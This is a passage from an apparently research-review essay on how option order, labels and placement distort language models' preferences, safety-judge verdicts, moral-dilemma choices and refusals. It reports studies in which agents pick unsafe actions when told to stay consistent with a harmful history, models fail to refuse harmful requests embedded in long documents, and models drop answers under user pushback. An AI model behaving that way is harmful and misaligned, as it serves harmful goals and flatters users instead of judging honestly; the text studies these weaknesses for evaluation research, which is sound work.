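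A single set of utilities may also misdescribe a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car. They used random labels, four wordings and both orders. Even within one wording and one order, the choices formed more cycles than any single noisy ranking could produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Some inconsistency is therefore neither an order effect nor random noise around one ranking, and a better fit after averaging doesn't mean the remaining inconsistency reflects indifference.

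### Flips between nearly identical stories

In April 2026, Lech Mazur, posting as @LechMazur (2026), released a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median judge flipped on 45% of "decisive" pairs, a term that presumably excludes ties. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%. According to *Ingest*, a description of the benchmark's repository from the day of the announcement, it contained 193 story pairs and 10,422 answers. With each pair shown in two orders, that is 27 answers for each of 386 prompts, which is consistent with 27 judges answering each prompt once.

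A noisy judge can flip its verdict even if it ignores position. If it picks one story with probability $p$ in either order, it flips with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to separate noise from order effects. GPT-5.4's flip rate is above the limit, so its choices must have depended on the order. The median flip rate is below it, so noise alone could produce that many flips.

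Even GPT-5.4's flips can't show that position overrode a preference. Two versions of a story that differ by a few light edits may be equally good, and picking the same slot twice is a reasonable response to a tie. The benchmark measures how judges choose when the options barely differ, so its flip rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary comparisons. For those, Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench among judges from the same spring.

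The results from Awuni and colleagues are harder to explain as indifference. Their judges came from four open model families and compared ordinary answers to general questions. Verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs overall and on 78.8% for Gemma 2. The first answer won 77.8% of the time, so nearly all reversals favored the first slot. The judges could declare a tie instead of defaulting to "A" when they had no preference, but they did so on only 3.4% of trials on average. Indifference also fits poorly with the earlier finding that position mattered more between different responses than between identical ones.

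### Preferences hidden by order

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested whether models still prefer one option when their choices flip with the order. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the better of two paint colors for a child's room, or the stronger of two resumes. The options came in four quality tiers, and the researchers picked pairs in which neither option won consistently. The models answered with the name of the color or candidate, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the results.

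At temperature zero, the models chose the same slot at least 98% of the time for all 12 color pairs (three models and four tiers). On that evidence, they could have been indifferent between the colors. The researchers then raised the temperature to 1 and repeated each comparison 600 times, half in each order.

Their example shows why randomness helps. Suppose two options are worth 5 and 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, whichever option comes first always wins, so each wins half the time across the two orders. Adding uniform random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the option that comes first makes the better option win 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its average of 62.5% reveals the preference for it.

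Yin and colleagues call a preference robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature zero and wins more than half the time at temperature 1. They call it fragile if order decides the choice at temperature zero but one option wins significantly more often at temperature 1. If neither option wins significantly more often, they classify the model as indifferent.

Order made models choose options they otherwise ranked lower. Fragile preferences appeared in eight of the 12 color pairs and five of the 12 resume pairs. After a strict correction for running 12 tests, five of those color pairs and four of those resume pairs remain significant. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature zero, it favored the second slot in this tier, so it chose Oyster whenever Pale Linen came first.

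These preferences were small, as expected from pairs selected to be close. The largest was Llama 3 8B's 66% to 34% preference between two resumes. The study shows that position can override a weak preference, but it can't show how strong a preference must be for position not to override it.

The test can also miss preferences when the position effect is strong. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second resume 99% of the time in the Mediocre tier, even at temperature 1. Its preference between the resumes came out at 50–50, which counts as indifference, but a position effect that strong would bring the total close to 50–50 almost regardless of what the model preferred. By the formula from *OSCAR*, a resume that would normally win 73% of comparisons would win about 51%, which is too close to 50% to detect in 600 trials.

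The position preference also changed direction depending on the quality of the options. The table gives the percentage of resume comparisons at temperature 1 in which the first candidate won.

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

The colors showed a similar pattern, including for the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, which chose the first color 91% of the time in the top tier and 2% in the bottom tier. Each tier contained only one color pair per model, so this pattern needs testing on more material.

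Indifference doesn't obviously explain why a model that always chooses the first option would switch to always choosing the second when both are poor. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard, overrating options above it and underrating those below it, but they don't test this. A safety judge that behaved the same way could favor the first of two good answers and the second of two bad ones, yet show no net position bias on a test set containing both kinds of pairs.

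### Choosing between harmless and harmful tasks

None of those experiments concerns safety. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) tested whether models lean toward harmless tasks over harmful ones. The prompt is a message in which a user describes a harmless task, such as calculating the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice, and a harmful one, such as planning a terrorist attack. The user assigns heads to one task and tails to the other, then flips a coin to decide which to request. The text stops just before the result, and Nguyen measures the probabilities the model gives to "heads" and "tails". Nothing in the prompt favors either result, so a neutral prediction is 50–50.

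A model might favor the first task or the word "heads" for reasons unrelated to harm. Nguyen therefore uses four versions of each pair. Let $s$ be the preference for the harmless task, $f$ the preference for the first task and $h$ the preference for heads. If the three simply add up, the advantage of the harmless task in each version is:

| | Harmless task gets heads | Harmless task gets tails |
|---|---|---|
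| Harmless task comes first | $s+f+h$ | $s+f-h$ |
| Harmless task comes second | $s-f+h$ | $s-f-h$ |

The average of the four is $s$. Comparing the rows gives $f$, and comparing the columns gives $h$. A plain swap that moved the word "heads" along with the first task couldn't separate $f$ from $h$.

Nguyen ran 400 prompts built from 10 harmless and 10 harmful tasks. Models without chat training stayed close to neutral. Most chat models favored the harmless task, by 8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 66 points for Qwen 2.5 14B (83% against 17%). Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the harmful one. Some models also noticeably favored "heads", which would have looked like a safety preference if heads had always meant the harmless task.

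Nguyen also asked six chat models directly which task they would prefer to perform, with the options in both orders. They chose the harmless task all 1,200 times, so none of the 600 comparisons flipped. Position therefore doesn't override every safety preference. But a dice problem and a terrorist attack differ much more than the answers safety judges often compare.

### What would decide between the two readings

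Letting the model declare a tie is the easiest check. If flips come from indifference, they should mostly turn into ties. However, a model that says it is indifferent may still choose as if it had a preference. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models told to simulate users with no color preference. The models correctly reported that the users had none, but when they had to pick a phone-case color, their choices still shifted with the user's attitude to risk. The paper measured shifts separately within each option order and found similar ones in 38% to 76% of test cases, depending on the model.

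Graded verdicts provide more information than a single letter. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If the scores in the two orders are $m_1$ and $m_2$, then

$$q=\frac{m_1-m_2}{2}, \qquad b=\frac{m_1+m_2}{2},$$

where $q$ is the preference for the response that came first in the first order and $b$ is the preference for slot A. A judge that answers "A much better" and then, after the swap, "A slightly better" has flipped. Its scores of 2 and 1 still give $q=0.5$, a small preference for one response, and $b=1.5$. This calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it works less well near the ends. In the study's own data, two judges with a small preference for slot B still tracked quality, while position dominated the verdicts of a third.

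A more direct test is to change the judge's position preference. If the judge is indifferent between the answers, pushing it toward the other slot should change which slot wins but not how many pairs flip. Weakening the position preference should produce fewer flips if it is overriding the judge's preferences between answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tried this with a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge, using four calls per pair and counting even splits as ties. At temperature zero, 905 of Qwen's 929 ties came from choosing whichever answer appeared first in all four calls.

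Pushing Qwen toward the second slot reduced its net position preference from 23.5 points to 1.8. Ties became less common in a pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards, but the drop in the temperature-1 test was only 1.8 points and could have been chance. Pushing Gemma further toward the first slot increased ties by 8.3 points. This shows that a stronger position effect can override preferences, but not that the original effect did. The experiment missed the success criterion set in advance, so it gives the second reading only modest support.

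Comparisons with other options would provide the most decisive evidence. A model that values $a$ and $b$ equally should choose them equally often over $c$, $d$ and $e$. If it chooses $a$ consistently more often, it prefers $a$ to $b$ even though its verdict on that pair flipped. The method in *Utility Engineering* could test this by fitting utilities only to the pairs that didn't flip, then checking the utility gap between the two options in each flipped pair. Gaps close to zero would support indifference, while gaps spread out up to some limit would mean that position was overriding real preferences, and the limit would estimate $\delta$. For safety judgments, the test needs several answers to the same request that differ in safety, and each judge must compare every pair in both orders.

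## Reordering the options in moral dilemmas, safety tests and scoring rubrics

Many safety tests give a model a fixed list of options and record which one it picks. The options may be two choices in a moral dilemma, four actions an agent could take, the lettered answers to a benchmark question or the levels of a scoring rubric. They are usually much shorter than the responses that judges compare, often just a word or a sentence. In most lists, each option has a label, such as a letter, a number or the word "yes", so a model can favor either a label or a position in the list.

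### Slot or letter

Changing the options' letters but not their order shows whether a model favors certain positions or certain letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that most of the bias on multiple-choice questions came from the letters. The models they tested gave some letters a higher probability than others, regardless of the options' content.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) got a different result with newer models. Each question describes something a narrator did, and the model judges whether it was wrong or acceptable. In one format, the two verdicts are labeled with letters, and Huang and Zhang tested both orders and both ways of assigning the letters. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, but GPT-5 mini leaned toward whichever verdict was listed last, by up to 12.9 points.

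### Swapping the two sides of a dilemma

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) report the most reassuring results, in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two parties, such as a boy or an elderly man, and translated them into 107 languages. The prompt lists the parties as bullet points without letter labels, and the model completes a sentence about which one the car should save. Of the 19 models, 18 made the same choice at least 94% of the time when the parties were listed in the reverse order. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent, at 99.5%, and GPT-3 the least, at 87.1%.

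GPT-4o mini is also the judge whose safety win rates moved by 23 points when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant changed the order of the answers. How consistent it is probably depends on how close the options are. In the trolley problems, it had extreme preferences, such as saving humans over pets every time, and a small position effect can't change a choice like that. People are more divided, and the four models whose choices came closest to theirs were all among the six least consistent.

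Reversing the options changes verdicts more often in dilemmas without a clear answer. The MoralChoice dataset includes 680 short scenarios in which neither of two possible actions is clearly right. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, gave these scenarios to Gemma 4 4B, a small open model. Reversing the two actions changed its verdict in 14.3% of them.

The researchers then trained the model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs in both orders, and learned to write more like the winning arguments. After training, reordering the options changed its verdict in only 6.6% of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, or about 45, although the training had not used MoralChoice. The models ran at temperature 0.7, so some verdicts would change even if the options stayed in the same order. Training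 made the model more decisive, which would reduce this noise along with any order effect.

The trained model's moral judgment didn't improve along with its consistency. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a situation slightly more often. Consistency was also easy to obtain without training. Four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut its flips to 2.1%, and four arbitrary examples cut them to 4.3%.

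The gain also did not carry over to another task. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model judge which of two human-written arguments was better, showing it 15,000 pairs in both orders. Its flip rate rose with training, from about 30% to 38.5%. Training therefore made the model less sensitive to order on the dilemmas but more sensitive on the arguments, and a developer who tested only one task would miss this difference.

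### Rankings built from many choices

Researchers often combine a model's moral choices into a ranking of its values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rankings change when the options are reordered. They showed five models pairs of short stories, each violating one of seven principles such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a model's 21 choices contain no cycles, they rank the violations from worst to least bad. Each model judged six sets of stories, with every pair shown in both orders.

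Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of the 30 sets, giving either a different ranking or a different pattern of cycles. This is a much stricter standard than the one used for the trolley results, because one changed choice among the 21 can be enough to change the ranking. If each choice independently had a 90% chance of staying the same after the swap, all 21 would stay the same only 11% of the time, which is close to the 13% of sets (4 of 30) that were stable. The individual choices may therefore have been about as stable as those in the other studies, though flips aren't really independent.

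Some sets were much less stable. In one set, the model Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in the original order and the second least bad in the reversed order. Between the two full rankings, 18 of the 21 pairs changed direction, so Grok was mostly choosing by position.

None of this was visible when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all sets and both orders. Four of the five models then appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. A counterbalanced average can therefore produce a ranking of values that the model doesn't apply in any particular case.

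### Yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question is a list of two options. Someone who approves of an action should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?", but language models often give the same answer to both. They could be favoring the word "yes" or "no", the option printed first or last, or the affirmative verdict.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes using 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. Let $d$ measure the surplus of "yes" answers:

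$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{oppose?}) - 1.$$

A consistent model scores zero. A model that always answers yes scores 1, and one that always answers no scores −1. Huang measured $d$ with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. The two results give

$$\text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}.$$

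A positive position term is a pull toward the option printed first, and a positive word term is a pull toward "yes".

To isolate the effect of the verdict, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, then independently varied the question, the assignment of the labels and the printed order. Any bias that remains after averaging over all eight versions is toward the affirmative verdict, whatever its label or position. The table shows three of the models. The scores for the versions with "no" printed first are derived from the other published numbers.

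| Model | "Yes" first | "No" first | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.49 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

When "yes" was listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered "no", whether asked if it approved or if it opposed. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly, but it looked nearly unbiased when "no" was listed first because its biases toward the word "no" and toward the last option canceled out. An evaluator who used only that order would have missed both large biases.

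GPT-5.6 Luna would pass an order check and a word check, but it had the strongest preference for the affirmative verdict of any model in the study. This preference did not show in the yes-or-no format, presumably because an opposite preference for the word "no" offset it. It appeared again with every other set of neutral labels Huang tested. Reordering the options can't reveal it, because it isn't an order effect.

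All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one statistically significant bias, though Huang didn't correct for the number of tests, so some of the smallest biases may be due to chance. The direction of the position effect depended on the format. In the yes-or-no format, Gemini models leaned toward the first option and the Claude models with sizable effects leaned toward the last, but the same model could lean the other way with different labels.

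When the models rated the two courses of action on numerical scales instead, their ratings agreed well across 24 equivalent versions of the question. The models therefore had a stance on the dilemmas that Huang could measure, but the yes-or-no format distorted it.

### Order effects when a user pushes back

Order had less influence in Huang and Zhang's study, which is mainly about sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to abandon an answer when a user disagrees. The model judges the narrator's action, a user pushes back, and the model answers again. The order of "wrong" and "acceptable" could affect either answer, so the researchers checked several possibilities on ten models.

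Reversing the order of the options in the first question changed the measured effect of the pushback in 5 of 60 comparisons, by at most 8.5 points. Using one order in the first question and the other in the follow-up changed it in 4 of 60, by at most 6.4 points. Both counts are close to the roughly three in 60 expected by chance with 95% intervals.

The order within the follow-up question mattered in 20 of 90 comparisons, where chance alone would produce four or five. Most of the 20 involved GPT-5 mini. It favored the first verdict by up to 15.8 points when replying freely, but favored the last in both the lettered and yes-or-no formats, by up to 23.3 points in the yes-or-no format. A correction estimated from its free replies would have made its yes-or-no answers worse.

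The initial judgments were also stable. Each model judged each vignette 33 times, 21 times with the verdicts in one order and 12 in the other. All 33 answers agreed for 83% of model-vignette pairs. On average, the verdict listed first gained 2.1 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies, which makes their results easier to compare. Averaged over both print orders, its surplus of "no" answers was 40 points in Huang's dilemmas. In Huang and Zhang's vignettes, no model had a surplus above 6.6 points before the user pushed back. The bias may have been smaller because most of the vignettes were easy for the models, or because the model's earlier answer was still in the conversation when it answered again. A small order effect on everyday moral questions is therefore weak evidence that the effect will be small on hard ones, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

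### Are people any different?

People's answers can depend on order too. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with people who had done the same tasks in a 2019 experiment. In one task, participants estimate which of two people at a hospital, a man and a woman, is the doctor and which is the nurse. They then learn that one of the two performed surgery, and estimate again. Either before or after both estimates, they are also asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. In another task, participants rate someone who was told that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and judged the man more likely to be the doctor.

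In two of the comparisons, order changed the models' answers but not people's. The models rated the person differently depending on whether the scenario introduced the man or the woman first. Their estimates also changed with the order of the questions in a version of the estimation task about pilots and flight attendants.

In the hospital version, though, question order also affected people. The effect size was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that every answer in one order exceeds every answer in the other. This scale measures how reliably the answers differ, not how far apart they are. Claude's typical estimate moved only from 100% to 95%, but all 210 of its estimates in one order were exactly 100%, so even a small shift produced a large effect size. People's estimates vary more, so the same shift would produce a smaller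 effect size.

Vitali and Banaji changed the order of questions and of the people described but kept the list of answers the same, so their results don't show whether people are less sensitive than models to the order of options. Wasson and colleagues note that people show similar reversals in moral choices when the framing or the order changes. An order effect in a model's moral choices is a problem for anyone measuring them, but it isn't a sign that the model judges in a distinctly nonhuman way.

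### An agent choosing among four actions

The clearest case of option order changing a safety result is in *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), which tests whether AI agents continue a harmful course of action. Each of the 100 scenarios gives the agent a history of three harmful actions and a list of four possible next steps. In one scenario, the agent has joined a chat for leaked exam papers, bought one and studied from it. It can now report the leak, hand the paper over for a ruling, keep using it quietly or share the answers with friends. Two of the options are safe and two are unsafe.

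Seventeen models chose actions under two system prompts. The neutral prompt only tells the model to pick an action. The consistency prompt adds one sentence telling it to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. Several models that never chose an unsafe action under the neutral prompt did so more than 90% of the time under the consistency prompt.

Rodríguez Salgado repeated the test on five models with the options in three new orders, to check that the result didn't come from a preference for a certain position in the list. The table shows the percentage of unsafe choices under each prompt and the gap between the two.

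| Model | Neutral, original order | Neutral, new orders | Consistency, original order | Consistency, new orders | Gap, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 98 | 91.0 | 98 → 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 96 | 95.0 | 96 → 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 47.3 | 100 | 100.0 | 24 → 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 42.0 | 98 | 98.0 | 50 → 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13 | 14.0 | 55 | 49.7 | 42 → 36 |

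The paper's main finding holds up, since the added sentence greatly increased unsafe choices whatever the order. However, the paper's claim that the gap stayed within a few points for every model is wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's gap more than doubled, because its unsafe rate fell by almost 29 points under the neutral prompt but stayed at 100% under the consistency prompt.

That fall also changes how Gemini compares with other models. Under the neutral prompt, Gemini's unsafe rate in the original order was 76%, compared with 48% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the new orders, the two were only five percentage points apart. Averaged across all four orders, Gemini's unsafe rate was 54.5%.

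Rodríguez Salgado attributes the fall to a preference for the third option. The labels changed along with the positions, so the cause could equally be a preference for the label "action_c". The models that almost always chose safely under the neutral prompt did so in every order, which fits the pattern in the trolley problems. Order had the most influence on the model that was divided between safe and unsafe actions.

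In a second control, Rodríguez Salgado kept the consistency prompt and replaced some of the harmful actions in the history with safe ones, but always left the remaining harmful actions at the end. Gemini chose an unsafe action 4% of the time with an all-safe history and 100% of the time with one harmful action. It may have been following its most recent action, in which case a harmful action followed by two safe ones would have had much less effect. Testing that sequence would separate the effect of the number of harmful actions from the effect of their position.

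### Multiple-choice safety benchmarks

Several safety benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. SafetyBench tests models on safety, and WMDP tests them on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *When Benchmarks are Targets* found that on ordinary benchmarks, small changes such as reordering the options moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

How a position bias affects a safety score depends on how the correct answers are distributed over the letters. If they are spread evenly, a model that favors one letter gains on some questions and loses on others, with a net loss whenever the preference overrides what the model knows. The lower score makes the model look less safe on SafetyBench but safer on WMDP, where a low score suggests that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. If the correct answers are concentrated on one letter, a model can gain or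 lose points merely by favoring or avoiding that letter.

Each question in LongSafetyBench, a test from *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), follows a long text that may contain harmful material. The four options usually represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, noticing the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely. In the published example, the options appear in that order, so the safe response is D. If every question used this order, a model that favored the last option would appear to notice the danger and respond safely.

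The researchers also recorded answers differently across models. For most models, they took the letter with the highest next-token score, which a preference for a letter affects most directly. They couldn't see those scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they took its choice from its written reply. We can't assume the two methods share the same bias, because GPT-5 mini's bias changed direction between formats. Running each question with the safe option in every position, and reading all models' answers the same way, would remove most of the doubt.

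### Rubrics as lists of options

The order of options may still matter when a judge grades one response at a time, with no second response to swap. A rubric usually describes what each score means, and the judge has to pick one of those descriptions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this is a multiple-choice question. They tested six open models on general quality, using stories, news summaries and answers to ordinary questions. None of the material concerned safety, but graders that rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 use the same kind of list.

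Judges give some scores more often than others regardless of order, so counting how often they pick the first description doesn't by itself show position bias. Xu and colleagues therefore printed the five descriptions in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position and each description keeping its number. A judge influenced only by content would then pick each position 20% of the time, however generous or strict it was.

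When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last description in the rubric 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias. Writing the descriptions as prose instead of a list made the bias somewhat stronger on average, so the list layout wasn't the cause.

For most judges, the bias also varied with the number of levels and was weakest with three or five and strongest with two or nine. With two levels, the researchers' measure of bias, Cramér's V, equals the difference between how often the judge picks the first description and how often it picks the second. For Gemma 3 27B it averaged 0.17, or a split of about 59% to 41%, where an unbiased judge would split 50–50. Many safety graders use two levels, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

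Some rubrics instead have the judge score several criteria in one reply. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of criteria such as coherence, fluency and relevance, and found that a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the material, and the largest gap was 0.80 points. The judge has already written more scores when it reaches a criterion lower in the list, so the effect could come from those earlier scores as well as from the position itself. If a safety rubric covers harmfulness, honesty and helpfulness together, a harmfulness score given first may not be comparable with one given last.

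These shifts can change which response ranks first. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses by their rubric scores, once with the score descriptions in the usual order and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall position bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of them, because its scores for individual responses still varied with the order. Some of these changes may come from ties, since a five-point scale probably gives several candidates the same score in a fixed order at temperature zero, while averaging over ten orders produces fractions that separate them. The figures therefore measure how often the choice of procedure changes the top response. Order could have made a judge prefer a clearly worse response much less often.

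## Refusals when a request moves within the prompt or the conversation

Researchers test whether placement affects refusals by moving a request, or the text around it, without changing the request itself. They might put the request before, inside, or after a long document, or late in a conversation.

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests for three reasons. Its threshold for refusing may have risen, so a request has to look worse before the model refuses. It may have become worse at detecting harm. Or it may have lost general competence in a long prompt, in which case it also fails at harmless tasks. The first two changes make the model more dangerous, but the third can make it less dangerous because the model completes fewer harmful tasks.

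### Separating threshold, ability and competence

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the first two causes with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

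$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ from the utility model earlier. The first number, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, $c$, is the threshold, and a higher value means that the model is less willing to refuse anything.

Suppose that moving a request lowers refusals of unsafe requests from 90% to 70%. The numbers are invented.

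| | Refuses unsafe | Refuses safe | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original placement | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| New placement, if only the threshold changed | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| New placement, if the model became worse at noticing harm | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Testing only unsafe requests cannot distinguish the last two rows. Detecting a loss of competence requires another measurement, such as how often the model completes harmless tasks placed in the same position.

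Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the method to system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the threshold, but only 8% in $d'$. All 13 models had a lower threshold when the prompt prioritized refusing (0.30 on average) than when it prioritized answering (0.55). At a $d'$ of 2.4, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

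The three newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so there is little evidence about them. The study also varied the wording of the system prompt, not its placement or that of the request. Its results make threshold shifts a plausible explanation for placement effects, but none of the placement studies below calculates $d'$ and $c$, which would test that explanation.

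### An instruction before or after a document

The largest test of this kind is *LongSafety*, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which models write full replies. It is separate from the similarly named LongSafetyBench, the multiple-choice test in the previous section. Crowd workers collected documents averaging 5,424 words on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and fake news. For each document, they wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe reply, and the researchers kept the riskiest instruction, which gave them 1,543 test cases.

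Each model received every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. For comparison, each model also received the instruction alone. GPT-4o mini, playing three different roles, judged whether each reply was safe, and its verdicts matched human labels 92% of the time on a test set of 500 replies. A case counted as safe only if the replies to both placements were safe.

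All 16 models scored between 12 and 61 points lower with the document. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

The comparison is also uneven because a model has to give one safe reply with the instruction alone, but two with the document, one in each order. A model that replied safely 70% of the time in each order, independently, would score 49% even if the document had no effect. Real replies aren't independent, since a request that gets an unsafe reply in one order is probably more likely to get one in the other. Requiring two safe replies therefore lowers the score by less than this example suggests, but it still lowers it.

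The published scores still allow a lower limit on the document's effect. Let $s$ be the share of cases that were safe in both orders and $p$ the average share of safe replies over the two orders. Every case that failed the test contains at least one unsafe reply out of two, so

$$1 - p \ge \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p \le \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

If the model was safe more often than this with the instruction alone, the document must have lowered its safety in at least one order. The third column of numbers shows the score each model would get if the document had no effect and the two replies were independent.

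| Model | Safe, instruction alone (%) | Safe in both orders (%) | Expected from the rule alone (%) | Minimum effect of the document (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 | 17.5 |

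The scoring rule can't account for the whole fall in 10 of the 16 models, though in principle it could for the other six. Mixtral's score is almost exactly what the rule would produce by itself. The minimums in the last column are very conservative because they assume that no case failed in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B's safety probably fell by much more than 17.5 points, but not necessarily by the 60.8 points that a direct comparison gives.

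The combined score also doesn't show which order was safer. Lu and colleagues describe two cases, one with Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with Llama 3.1 70B, in which the model gave an unsafe reply when the instruction came first and a safe one when it came last. They suggest that the models paid too little attention to an instruction thousands of words back. Two selected examples can't establish how common this was, or whether the reverse happened as often. Publishing the rate for each order would show which was safer, without any new experiments.

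Two further tests help explain why the document mattered. In one, Lu and colleagues paired 400 instructions with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all equally long. All four models were least safe with the original document, so length alone doesn't explain the result. In the other, they added a safety reminder to the prompt. GPT-4o's safety score rose from 40% to 87%, and a stronger reminder raised it to 95%. These gains fit a change in the threshold for refusing better than an inability to notice harm, since GPT-4o could evidently recognize most of the requests as harmful. However, *LongSafety* contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the reminder also makes GPT-4o refuse those.

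### Requests stated outright in a long text

Newer models did much better in a control test from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). Fu, Shahgir and colleagues inserted 100 plainly harmful requests word for word at random points in the text of a book, then asked a neutral question about the inserted material. With no book text, all 15 models responded safely every time. The average rate of safe responses was 96% with 16,000 tokens of text and 95% with 64,000.

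Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of that small decline, falling from 100% to 72% and then 55%. The other 14 models still averaged 97% at the longest length. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% at every length.

A reply counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest harm score, for fully meeting the harmful goal. Partial answers therefore counted as safe, as did replies from a model that never found the request. In a matching test with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% as the text grew to 64,000 tokens, so its 99% safety score at that length may include some harmful requests that it missed.

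Gemini 3 Flash's results are easier to interpret because it fully met the harmful goal in 45% of cases at 64,000 tokens, so in those cases it had found the request and could carry it out. Either its threshold for refusing had risen or it no longer recognized the harm. These explanations can't be distinguished without its refusal rate on similar harmless requests.

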